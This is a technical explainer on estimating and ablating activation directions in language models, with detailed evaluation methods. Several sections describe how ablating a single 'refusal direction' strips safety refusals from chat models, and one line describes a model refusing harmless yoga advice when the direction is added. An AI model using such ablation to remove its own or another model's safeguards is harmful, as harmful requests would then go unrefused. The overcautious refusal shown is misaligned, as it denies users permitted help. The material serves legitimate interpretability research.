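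Even the better method had trouble when the unintended behaviour resembled the intended one, as with power seeking and wealth seeking. In one such case, it gave less weight to the good examples and moved the direction further towards the unintended behaviour. Contrast sets for theory of mind are likely to have this problem even if nobody corrupts them. A story about a false belief usually also contains a person, a hidden object, a change of place and a surprise, and no method of averaging can identify which of these features the developer meant to target.

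## Testing whether one direction is enough

A good contrast set lets a developer estimate one direction accurately, but the behaviour may depend on several. The strongest evidence that one direction can be enough comes from refusal.

### Refusal in thirteen chat models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a difference-in-means direction that, when ablated, made the model refuse far fewer of the harmful requests it would normally refuse. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that it could not give them because yoga can be dangerous.

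The models' other abilities changed little. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction raised or lowered scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (maths word problems) by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

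Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They computed many candidate directions for each model and kept the one that performed best, so the result shows that such a direction exists but not that it is the only one. They also point out that the direction may represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself, and that this would lead the model to refuse.

### Many directions can control one behaviour

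In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) replaced averaging activations with gradient descent, which improves a direction in small steps, to find directions that control refusal but leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Ablating these directions did less damage than ablating the difference-in-means direction. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 67.9. Part of the damage therefore came from the method of estimating the direction, not from the loss of refusal.

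They also found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the mixtures of several perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … that contain no negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with every λ ≥ 0

Every direction in the cone has to control the behaviour on its own. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions.

Many directions can each control a behaviour even if a developer needs to remove only one, so this need not contradict the earlier finding. Suppose a later layer produces the behaviour whenever the two entries of an activation add up to more than 3. Examples with the behaviour sit at (2, 2) and examples without it at (0, 0). Ablating the direction (1, 0) turns (2, 2) into (0, 2), whose entries add up to 2, so the behaviour stops. Ablating (0, 1) instead gives (2, 0) and also stops it. Adding four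 units of either direction to (0, 0) starts it. Every direction between these two works as well, so this toy model has a two-dimensional cone, but ablating any one direction in it is enough to stop the behaviour. The dimension of a cone therefore measures how much choice a developer has in picking a direction, not how many directions they must remove.

Even if two directions are at right angles, removing one at an early layer changes what later layers compute, which may change how much of the other direction those layers add. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that can each be removed without affecting the others at any layer. They found several for refusal and take this as evidence that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

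Cones also exist for behaviours other than refusal. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which models had to judge with "Yes" or "No". It looked for directions that turn a correct "Yes" into "No" when ablated. A single direction changed at least 98.6% of the answers in each of the five models. Random directions drawn from five-dimensional cones still changed at least 97% of the answers in the three larger models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only 65% in Qwen 3B and 27% in Gemma 2B.

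It is less clear that these directions represent truth. The researchers allowed the model to output only "Yes" or "No". They ablated the direction on true statements to get "No" and added it on false statements to get "Yes". A direction that represents saying "yes" would pass both tests. Asking whether each statement is false would help distinguish such a direction from one that represents truth, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

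### How many directions a behaviour needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ask how many directions a developer has to use. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably induce and suppress a behaviour. To suppress it with k perpendicular directions, one subtracts the activation's component along each:

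x' = x − r₁(r₁·x) − … − r_k(r_k·x)

They score adding the direction by the share of answers that are coherent and show the behaviour, and ablating it by the share that are coherent and don't show it. The score has to include coherence because otherwise a model that produces gibberish would count as having successfully stopped refusing.

A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if each added direction up to t strengthens the developer's control, both when they add the directions and when they ablate them, and directions beyond t bring little or no improvement in either. For example, if the scores for adding and ablating were both 40% with one direction, 70% with two, 90% with three and 91% with five, the behaviour would need about three directions. If both scores levelled off at 30%, extra directions would have stopped helping before the developer could reliably control the behaviour.

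Wang and colleagues tested one, two, three and five dimensions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They found the directions in three ways, all starting from the differences between matched examples. K-means sorts the differences into k groups and averages each group, so one group gives the ordinary difference in means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences are largest overall. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average difference, then finds the directions along which the remainder varies most.

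They applied this to two kinds of refusal. In the first, the model refuses harmful requests, as it learned to do in safety training. In the second, the prompt tells the model to decline everything, and the user then asks something innocent, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion.

Removing safety refusal required ablating only one direction in both models. Ablating more directions added little, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues' result. Different methods also found different directions that worked about equally well, as expected if a cone of directions controls refusal.

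Five dimensions were not enough to remove refusal on instruction. In Llama, control with K-means directions largely stopped improving after three dimensions, and ablation still failed to suppress refusal on any of the four kinds of test prompt. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but made many answers incoherent. Directions taken from safety refusal also had little effect on refusal on instruction. A model may write "I cannot assist with that" in both cases, so a marker based on the text would count them as one behaviour, even though the same ablation works on only one of them.

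One possible explanation is that refusal on instruction draws on the general ability to follow instructions. A model told to decline everything may do so by the same process that lets it answer in rhyme when told to, and that process would be a capability rather than something a single direction turns on or off. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation or identify the mechanism.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The safety contrast set compared two kinds of request, while the other set compared two kinds of finished answer. Braun's comparison of prompt formats, described earlier, suggests that such a difference can change the direction greatly. Wang and colleagues also ablated in only some of the layers, so other layers could have written the components back. They still suppressed safety refusal, but ablating in only some layers may not be enough to suppress refusal on instruction.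 Their result shows that five directions found in these ways are not enough, but five better ones might be. Two fairly small models are also a narrow basis for a general claim.

### How ablating one direction can fail

A behaviour can survive the removal of the average difference if its examples form two clusters. Suppose all the examples without the behaviour sit at (0, 0), while half of the examples with it sit at (3, 0) and the other half at (0, 3). This might happen if a model represented flattery about poems and flattery about business plans differently.

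The average with the behaviour is (1.5, 1.5) and the average without it is (0, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is r = (0.71, 0.71), rounded. An example at (3, 0) has a component of 2.12 along r, and subtracting 2.12r = (1.5, 1.5) leaves (1.5, −1.5). The table shows the result for each group.

| Group | Before ablation | After ablating the average difference | After ablating two dimensions |
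|---|---|---|---|
| Without the behaviour | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| With the behaviour, first half | (3, 0) | (1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |
| With the behaviour, second half | (0, 3) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |

After the first ablation, both classes average (0, 0), so a later part of the model that only takes a weighted sum of the two entries will get the same average result for both. But one neuron in an MLP could output the first entry when it is positive and zero otherwise, and another could do the same for the first entry with its sign reversed. Adding their outputs gives 1.5 for every example with the behaviour and 0 for every example without it, so the model can still tell the classes apart perfectly. Ablating a second dimension puts all the examples at (0, 0), so the model can no longer tell them apart.

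Computing the difference in means again after the first ablation will not find the missing direction, because the difference is now zero. K-means with two groups finds it, since the averages of the groups are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and ablating the plane that contains both solves the problem. PCA subtracts the average first, so with one component it would find (0.71, −0.71), the direction along which the differences vary. Ablating that direction would move every example with the behaviour to (1.5, 1.5), leaving the average difference intact. This subtraction may also explain why Wang and colleagues got effective control of safety refusal in Llama with K-means and SVD but not with PCA.

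Low agreement among the examples can indicate such clusters, and splitting the contrast set by topic, as described earlier, would reveal them.

### What equal averages guarantee

If a developer makes the average activation the same for all the classes, no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the activation. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, proves this in the theorem behind a method called least-squares concept erasure, and also proves that the result holds only if the averages are equal. A linear predictor multiplies an activation by fixed weights W and adds a constant b. The theorem applies when predictions are scored with a convex loss, a penalty for error that never bends downwards. The usual penalties for training a classifier are convex.

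One half of the proof is short. With a convex loss, the average penalty over many predictions is at least as large as the penalty for the average prediction. And since the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction for that class's average activation. So for each class z,

average loss on class z ≥ loss of predicting b + W(average activation of z)

If every class has the same average activation μ, the prediction on the right is the constant b + Wμ, so a constant predictor does at least as well as any linear one. Conversely, the paper shows that if the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the most common loss, is a constant, then the class averages must be equal.

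Ablating the difference between two averages makes them equal, so the theorem covers it. LEACE achieves the same with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For a property that is either present or absent, let δ be the difference between the averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula simplifies to

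x' = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

LEACE moves each activation along δ, as directional ablation does, but the distance depends on Σ. It also leaves the overall average unchanged, whereas ablation sets the component along δ to zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two values. It would therefore leave the two clusters in the example as far apart as ablation does.

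A threshold can sometimes detect a behaviour even after the averages with and without it have become equal. Suppose that along some direction, examples without the behaviour all have the value 0, while 80% of those with it have the value 1 and 20% have −4. Both averages are 0, but the rule "greater than 0.5" finds 80% of the examples with the behaviour and gives no false alarms. The theorem allows this because counting right and wrong answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a random example with the behaviour above a random one without it, in this case 80% of the time.

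Belrose and colleagues still expect linear erasure to be largely effective in neural networks, because other research suggests that networks represent features in linear subspaces. That may be true of simple properties such as parts of speech, but every layer of a transformer computes nonlinear functions of the residual stream, so the theorem cannot rule out that the model still uses the property after erasure.

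The guarantee also applies only to the activations on which the averages agree, so concept scrubbing computes a new LEACE transformation at each layer, after changing the layers below. Directional ablation usually reuses one direction throughout the model. The averages at another layer may differ along a different direction, and ablation would leave that difference in place.

A developer can check whether the property remains after ablation by training a linear classifier and a small neural network to detect it from the ablated activations, then testing both on new examples. If only the neural network succeeds, the property has survived in a form that the theorem does not cover. This would not prove that the model uses the property, so the developer also needs to look at the model's answers.

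### Predicting whether a direction will work

Running the model at several values of k on many prompts takes a lot of compute. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that needs less. It uses the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the model into scores for the next token, as if the activation came from the last layer. Billa's measure, which can be called output-layer readability, is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", for example, "France" should score highest.

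Billa tested the readability measure on 24 concept families in five models. Each family had two possible answers, with about 22 consistently worded prompts for each. Billa added a difference-in-means direction to prompts with the other answer and recorded how much the probability of the target answer rose. A family's highest readability at any layer predicted its largest rise, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Continents had a readability of about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama-8B. Concepts related to odd and even numbers mostly had a readability below 0.05, and steering typically changed their probabilities by less than 0.01.

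The measure works because a model's output is roughly a linear function of its final activation. Adding a direction therefore changes the scores by roughly what the direction would contribute on its own. If that contribution does not favour the target token, steering has little effect. A concept can be detectable at a layer where steering fails. A trained linear classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers did nothing.

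Billa also trained a small neural network to adjust the activation before applying the logit lens, to test whether a concept was present in some other form. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, this recovered every answer, compared with 28% for the logit lens alone. When the information is present but in another form, Billa expects a difference-in-means direction to fail and suggests that nonlinear methods might work. If the answer can't be recovered with the network either, the model probably hasn't computed it by that layer, and no kind of steering there should help.

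The high correlations partly reflect concepts that were neither readable nor steerable. Among families with a readability above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in Llama-8B and two Qwen models. Some readable concepts also failed to respond to steering. Gender had a readability of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4, but that explanation seems incomplete, because the probability still had plenty of room to rise.

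All of these tests added a direction, and all of the answers were single tokens. Adding a direction changes an answer only if the direction favours the right token, but ablation can work by removing something the model needs in an intermediate step, even if no token corresponds to it. Low readability is therefore a reason to doubt steering but only weak evidence against ablation. The measure is also of little use for studying reasoning. In the Sally story, it would show the layer at which "basket" becomes the leading answer, but not how the model worked out what Sally believes.

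Liu, Li and Wu (2026) show in *Perturbation Probing* that adding one direction may rarely work, even for a clear target. To make models answer English prompts in Chinese, they subtracted the average output-layer vector for some common English words from the average for some common Chinese characters, and added the resulting direction. This switched the language on 99.1% of 580 prompts in Qwen3-4B and 99.0% in Qwen2.5-3B, counting only answers in fluent, factually correct Chinese. But the method worked in only 3 of the 19 models they tried.

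Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for success. The model must have had bilingual training, the behaviour must have a linear representation, and the ratio of the last layer's MLP contribution to the behaviour to what is already in the residual stream must lie between 0.3 and 1.1. The last condition is hard to interpret, because the method worked in Qwen3-4B even though the ratio they report for language there is 0.20, below that range. They also derived the conditions from the same 19 models, so the conditions still need testing on new ones. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with the number of directions. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures in Llama and Gemma models to a lack of bilingual training, since no direction can bring out a language that a model hardly knows.

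Adding a direction for mathematics, code, factual recall or step-by-step reasoning had no effect in any model. To check whether the source of the direction was the reason, Liu and colleagues repeated the tests in Qwen3-4B with a direction computed from paired examples, at many layers and four strengths. The mathematics direction again had no effect. The results for the other three were unclear because the automatic scoring was unreliable, so the evidence is strongest for mathematics. This evidence fits the distinction between tendencies and capabilities.

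Liu and colleagues added these directions but did not ablate them, so their failures show only that one direction is not sufficient to produce mathematical behaviour. That direction could still be necessary, and ablating it might still do harm. They also tried unit lesions. In Qwen2.5-3B, setting up to 200 language neurons to zero did not change the language of the answers, but adding a direction nearly always did. A failed unit lesion is therefore poor evidence that no direction controls a behaviour.

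### Clusters and curves

Real models may resemble the example with two clusters. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of several models and found that examples of one concept often form separate groups. They point out that steering with a single average difference makes sense if the examples with and without a behaviour form two clouds, one a shifted copy of the other. If each class has several groups, a single shift will be wrong for many of the examples.

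Abdullaev and colleagues therefore sort each class into groups, match the groups across the two classes, and compute a shift for each match. For a new activation, they average these shifts, giving more weight to shifts from nearby groups. In the earlier example, this would subtract about (3, 0) from an activation near (3, 0) and about (0, 3) from one near (0, 3), so both would land near (0, 0). They report that this method controlled behaviour better than a single shift in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including in a test on reducing toxic text.

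A developer who finds ten clusters may need to ablate fewer than ten directions, because several clusters can lie along the same few directions. Abdullaev and colleagues found that their shifts mostly lay in a low-dimensional subspace, and that keeping only its main directions worked as well or better.

Some representations may be curved. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If a model represents the days as evenly spaced points around a circle in a plane, ablating one direction in that plane flattens the circle into a line, and the model can still tell most of the days apart. Ablating the whole plane removes all the differences between them. Removing a curved representation can therefore require ablating more than one direction, but not necessarily many.

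Raval and colleagues tested for curvature in activations from four datasets about dispositions such as power seeking and wealth seeking. They trained neural networks to compress the activations into a smaller space, then compared the length of the shortest path that stays close to the data with that of a straight line. In a flat space, the ratio should be close to 1. Many ratios were well above 1, and the amount of distortion differed between concepts.

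These ratios are weaker evidence of curvature than they seem. The path length uses distances in the original activation space, while the straight-line length uses distances in the compressed space. If the network halved all distances when it compressed the activations, the ratio would be 2 even for flat data. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the networks' outputs differ, which may partly reflect a lack of data.

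The steering results are more useful. Raval and colleagues moved activations along curved paths instead of straight lines, and this worked better than linear steering on several behaviours in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On artificial data built on spheres of known curvature, the curved method had its clearest advantage when the curvature was high, where its results stayed about three times closer to the data. This does not mean that linear steering fails altogether. Like Abdullaev and colleagues' method, the curved method moves activations from one class towards another, and neither study establishes how many dimensions a developer must ablate to remove a behaviour.

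### What remains of the one-direction assumption

People who assume that a behaviour has one direction often also assume that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the idea that concepts are linear directions but drop the assumption that unrelated ones are perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

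Overlap between concepts could explain why one direction works on some prompts and not on others. According to Gao and colleagues, the difference between two activations mixes many concepts, in proportions that vary between examples. Two steering vectors can make the same angle with the ideal direction for an example and still have different effects, because their errors point towards different concepts. One can estimate the size of the error, but not whether it will help or hinder. Gao and colleagues report evidence for this pattern across 100 concepts and several models.

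When directions overlap, even a perfect estimate of the target's direction will include part of something else. If the directions of two concepts have a cosine of 0.3, ablating one removes 9% of a component along the other, which may damage other abilities. Overlap also means that the ablation can fail on a group of prompts even when the average result is good, so a developer should check the results prompt by prompt.

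One direction is still a sensible first guess for a behaviour that is either on or off. But the two kinds of refusal show that whether one direction is enough may depend on the context, even when the model writes the same words. A claim that a behaviour "has one direction" should therefore include the model and prompts used to test it.

If ablating one direction fails, the developer should first rule out a poor estimate of that direction, then look for groups among the examples and try ablating two, three and five dimensions on prompts from each context that matters. If the behaviour disappears at two or three dimensions and the answers stay coherent, ablating a small subspace is enough. If the behaviour persists at five while the answers become incoherent, as happened with refusal on instruction in Qwen, the directions probably carry something the model needs for other work, and removing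 more is unlikely to help.

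## Making the cut and measuring what else changed

Ablating a direction takes a few lines of code, but measuring its effects takes much longer. The developer first scores the target behaviour on held-out examples, which were not used to estimate the direction. The developer then repeats the ablation with a random direction and re-estimates the original direction from the other half of the data. Tests of other abilities and of the text's coherence come last because they take the longest and are unnecessary if the direction has already failed.

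### Scoring the target

*From Behavior to Mechanism* is a good example to follow for the first three steps. It studied Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's 80-layer model. When given a mildly awkward request, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, the model sometimes replies with a clarifying question instead of a draft. These replies are the derails mentioned earlier, and Llama gave 42 of them in response to 100 requests.

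The difference-in-means direction was computed from 50 of the requests, using activations from layer 40 at the last token before the answer. It was then ablated at all 80 layers while the model answered the other 50. The two halves then swapped roles, so each request was used once for estimation and once for testing. Testing on the same requests used to estimate the direction would have made the method look better than it is, because a direction estimated from only 50 examples in 8,192 dimensions partly reflects chance features of those examples.

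Without ablation, the model derailed on 21 of the 50 requests in the first test and on 23 in the second. Ablating the fitted direction lowered these counts to 9 and 5, while ablating a random direction gave 19 and 23. In the first test, 2 of the 9 were requests that the model had answered properly without ablation.

Every request went through all three versions of the model, so one can compare them request by request. If the ablation made no difference, each of the 16 changes in the first test would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the actual 14 to 2 is

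2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.004

In the second test, all 18 changes went the same way, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Ablating the random direction changed the labels of only four answers in the first test and none in the second. When the panel of language models that labelled the answers relabelled a sample of identical answers, 96.3% of the labels stayed the same, so about 2 in 50 could change because of the panel's inconsistency alone.

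Even if the count had been zero, the habit could have remained. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of answers will be absent from a sample of 50 about 36% of the time. If even rare cases matter, the developer needs hundreds or thousands of held-out prompts.

### Control ablations

A control ablation removes a random or unrelated direction to show how much damage any removal does. In the derail experiment, removing a random direction changed most of the texts. The model always chose its most probable next token, so a tiny disturbance that changed one token could change everything after it.

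A random direction is a fairly weak control for ablation, because activations usually have only a small component along it. In d dimensions, that component is typically about |x|/√d for an activation x. The median activation at layer 40 of Llama has a length of 12.1, so ablating a random direction there removes about 12.1/√8192 = 0.13, roughly 1% of the length. The component along the fitted direction may be much larger, so scaling both directions to length one does not make the two ablations equally large.

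*SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering, includes two stronger controls. One uses random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most, so that ablating the control also removes substantial variation. The other randomly flips the signs of the pair differences in the original contrast set before averaging them, which keeps the examples and calculation the same but removes the link to the behaviour. The resulting average can still overlap with the fitted direction, so the developer should check the cosine between them.

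A control can also match how much the fitted direction disrupts the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adjusted the strength of its control directions until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the fitted directions did. The fitted directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on the paper's scale (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the matched control, a random control and a control with shuffled labels all had almost no effect. For ablation, a developer can instead match the squared length removed from an activation by ablating several random directions together. Ablating k random directions removes about k/d of the squared length, where d is the number of entries in the activation. If the fitted direction accounts for 1% of the squared length and d is 4,096, about 41 random directions would remove as much.

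One random direction is not enough as a control, because some random directions happen to affect the target behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards and away from a category labelled "social", and a single random direction lowered the share of such stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The fitted direction had a much larger effect, but comparing it only with the unsteered model would have misjudged the size of that effect. A random direction can disturb something the behaviour depends on even when it is close to perpendicular to the fitted direction, as random directions nearly always are. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), their cosines with the fitted direction were about 0 ± 0.02.

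### The specific effect

The specific effect of an ablation is the target's loss under that ablation minus its loss under a control ablation. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction for additive steering, with five random directions as controls, and its average results varied little between them.

Without this subtraction, a destructive ablation can look very successful. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers damaged 11 models by setting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, to zero. They looked for lesions that made a model's answer resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. They asked the models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich,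 and a trained classifier judged the answers. The search found 54 successful lesions.

They then tried to undo each lesion by ablating a direction. They had computed this direction as the average activation on patients' transcripts minus the average on healthy speakers' transcripts. In 53 of the 54 cases, the answer stopped counting as the intended kind of aphasic speech. But ablating each of three random directions did the same in 51, 50 and 50 cases. The next table gives the specific effect for both studies, in percentage points.

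| Target | Loss, fitted direction | Loss, random direction | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derails, first test | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Derails, second test | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Aphasia-like answers | 98 | 93 | 5 |

Ablating the aphasia direction has by far the largest raw effect but the smallest specific effect, because removing almost any direction stopped these damaged models from giving aphasic answers. The classifier labelled 52 of the 53 answers as machine gibberish, so the ablation had not restored normal speech.

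The same subtraction works for side effects. If ablating the fitted direction lowers a model's score on maths problems by 3 points and the controls also lower it by 3, the loss isn't specific to the fitted direction, but users would still notice it. A developer should therefore report both losses and the difference between them.

### Estimating the direction again

Comparing the directions computed from two halves of the data shows how far to trust either one. In the derail study, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the random control direction.

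Under the simple noise model from earlier, this cosine also estimates how much of the true direction the ablation removes. Let r be the true direction and suppose each estimate has a cosine of c with it. Then

r₁ = c r + √(1 − c²) n₁

r₂ = c r + √(1 − c²) n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the errors, scaled to length one and at right angles to r. Two independent errors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles to each other, so r₁·r₂ ≈ c². As shown earlier, c² is the fraction of a component along r that ablating the estimate removes. A cosine of 0.82 between the halves therefore suggests that each ablation removed about 82% of that component and left 18%. By the earlier formula, a direction computed from all 100 requests would remove about 90%, but then no requests would remain for the test.

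This calculation cannot detect a confound, such as the length of the requests, that both halves share.

A direction can also classify well without being stable. The study used ridge regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, to fit another direction to the same data. This direction separated derails from other answers about as well as the difference in means did, but fitting it separately to each half of the data gave two directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.29.

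### What the surviving cases imply

Ablation reduced derails by more than half in one test and by almost four fifths in the other, so the direction matters a great deal. But some derails remained, so we can't claim that the direction accounts for all of the behaviour. They may remain partly because an imperfect estimate of the direction leaves 18% behind. The study also used the layer-40 direction at every layer, and the best direction at other layers may be somewhat different.

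Some requests may also be so unclear that almost any model would ask about them. To test this, the study trained a classifier on activations from a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of the answers. The classifier predicted the large model's derails with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 (guessing gives 0.5), so the wording of the requests must account for some of the behaviour. For those requests, a clarifying question may be the right reply.

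The model may also represent derailing along another direction. Additive steering provides some evidence against this, since subtracting a large multiple of the fitted direction reduced derails to zero on the same 50 requests where ablation left 9. But the subtracted vector was about as long as a typical activation, so it may have overridden a second mechanism instead of acting on the one that produced the derails.

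The easiest way to choose between these explanations is to read the cases where the behaviour survives. If they share a topic or a type of request, the developer can build a contrast set for that group and look for a second direction. If they are just the vaguest requests, the ablation may already have removed as much of the behaviour as it should.

### How overlap damages other abilities

If another useful direction overlaps with the one that the developer removes, it loses part of its length. Let u be a direction that some other ability depends on, and let c now be its cosine with the removed direction r. Ablation turns u into u' = u − c r. Its squared length is

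|u'|² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

so u keeps a length of √(1 − c²). At c = 0.2 this is 0.98, and at c = 0.7 it is 0.71.

A later layer that reads the property along the original direction u loses more of it. The layer receives u·u' = 1 − c², which is smaller than the remaining length because u' no longer points exactly along u.

| Cosine with the removed direction | Length kept | Signal kept along u |
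|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Removing several perpendicular directions reduces the squared length of a unit vector u by the sum of their squared cosines with u. If five directions each have a cosine of 0.4 with u, the sum is 5 × 0.16 = 0.8, and u keeps a length of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. This is one reason removing more directions can badly damage a model even when each one overlaps only moderately with anything else.

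Before testing any answers, a developer can compute a difference-in-means direction for each ability worth protecting and calculate these cosines. Noise in the estimates makes the overlap look smaller than it is. If each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.84 with the true one, the measured overlap is about 0.7 times the true overlap.

The damage also depends on the input text, because ablation hardly changes an activation that has almost no component along r. The ideal direction to remove is therefore one along which activations have a large component on examples of the target and almost none on all other text.

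### Testing other abilities and coherence

These calculations don't replace testing the ablated model. The most informative tests cover abilities close to the target behaviour, where overlap is most likely. After removing derails, for example, one test is to ask the model to book a restaurant without giving it a date. If the model invents a date instead of asking for one, it has lost the useful form of the habit along with the annoying one. The published results for the derail direction cover only derails, so they don't show whether this happens.

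General benchmarks are the next check, though they miss some changes. In 2026, researchers compared two chat models with versions that lacked the refusal direction. On a task that never prompted a refusal, stated confidence was higher without the direction in one model and lower in the other.

Coherence also needs its own measure. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used a check that is easy to copy. An answer passes if a standard compression program cannot shrink it to less than a quarter of its length, which rules out endless repetition, and if at least 80% of its non-space characters belong to English dictionary words. The check doesn't measure whether the answer makes sense, but it doesn't depend on a judge. The study's classifier labelled 13 of the 54 answers from undamaged models as gibberish, though all 54 passed the check. The developer should apply any coherence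 measure to the unablated model too.

### A selective removal and a destructive one

*LangFIR* shows how a removal can be selective. It started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. For each language, it kept the features that were active in every one of 100 sentences. It discarded those that were also active on strings of random tokens, since such features tend to respond to things like punctuation and spacing. Fewer than five features per language remained, and in four of the five languages the strongest one was highly active on its own language and close to zero on the others.

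The geometry above suggests why ablating a language's two strongest features harmed prediction mainly in that language. If activations on German text have almost no component along a Portuguese direction, removing that direction barely changes them. Ablating the English features, however, had little effect even on English text, perhaps because the model's representation of English is mixed with its general concepts and no small set of features isolates it.

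The aphasia directions did much more harm. Removing them from undamaged models changed all 54 answers. That alone is weak evidence of harm, because a random direction also changed many texts in the derail study. More worryingly, 20 of the 54 answers failed the coherence check, which all 54 had passed before the ablation. The study did not ablate random directions in the undamaged models, so we don't know how much of this damage was specific to the aphasia directions.

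These directions probably overlap with many others. Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning) look almost opposite, but their directions had median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90 with each other across models. Removing one would leave the other with about 44% to 61% of its length. A contrast between patients and healthy speakers seems to capture much of what makes any text well formed, which is necessary for everything a model writes.

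The two studies also differ in ways that favour the language features. *LangFIR* ablated one layer at a time and measured how well the model predicted existing text. The aphasia study ablated after every layer and let the model write its own answers, so an early mistake could lead to further ones.

### Zero is not always neutral

In three cases, all in Qwen3.5 models, removing the aphasia direction caused the classifier to classify an undamaged model's answer as aphasic. In the most extreme case, its probability of aphasia rose from 0.006 to 0.848. This may be because a component of zero along that direction was not neutral in those models.

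Suppose the component along r is usually −3 in examples with a behaviour and −5 in examples without it. Ablation sets both to 0, which is past −3 in the direction of the behaviour. The component no longer distinguishes the two classes, but later layers may process every input as a strong case of the behaviour. If the values were 5 with the behaviour and 3 without it, 0 would lie past the examples without the behaviour, and ablation might suppress the behaviour more strongly than intended.

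Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for this. Take an example and a matched partner from the other class. Let m be the midpoint between their two values, Δ the partner's value minus the example's own, and v the value that the ablation puts in place. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the example's component unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint between the example and its partner, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If the example's component is 5 and its partner's is 3, setting the example's component to zero gives λ = 2 × 4/(−2) = −4, far beyond the partner. Ahmad and colleagues developed the scale for single units, but the same arithmetic applies to a direction.

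The remedy is to set the component to the midpoint of the two class averages, m, which changes the formula for ablation to

x' = x − r(r·x − m)

This still gives every activation the same component along r. Running both versions shows whether the result depends on the choice of zero.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate how much a model relies on what the developer removed, because later layers often compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements.

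Researchers measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next token, and by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In most layers and for most prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because the replacement also disturbs every later layer that uses the output. In the examples they traced, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the score lowered it less, which partly made up for the loss.

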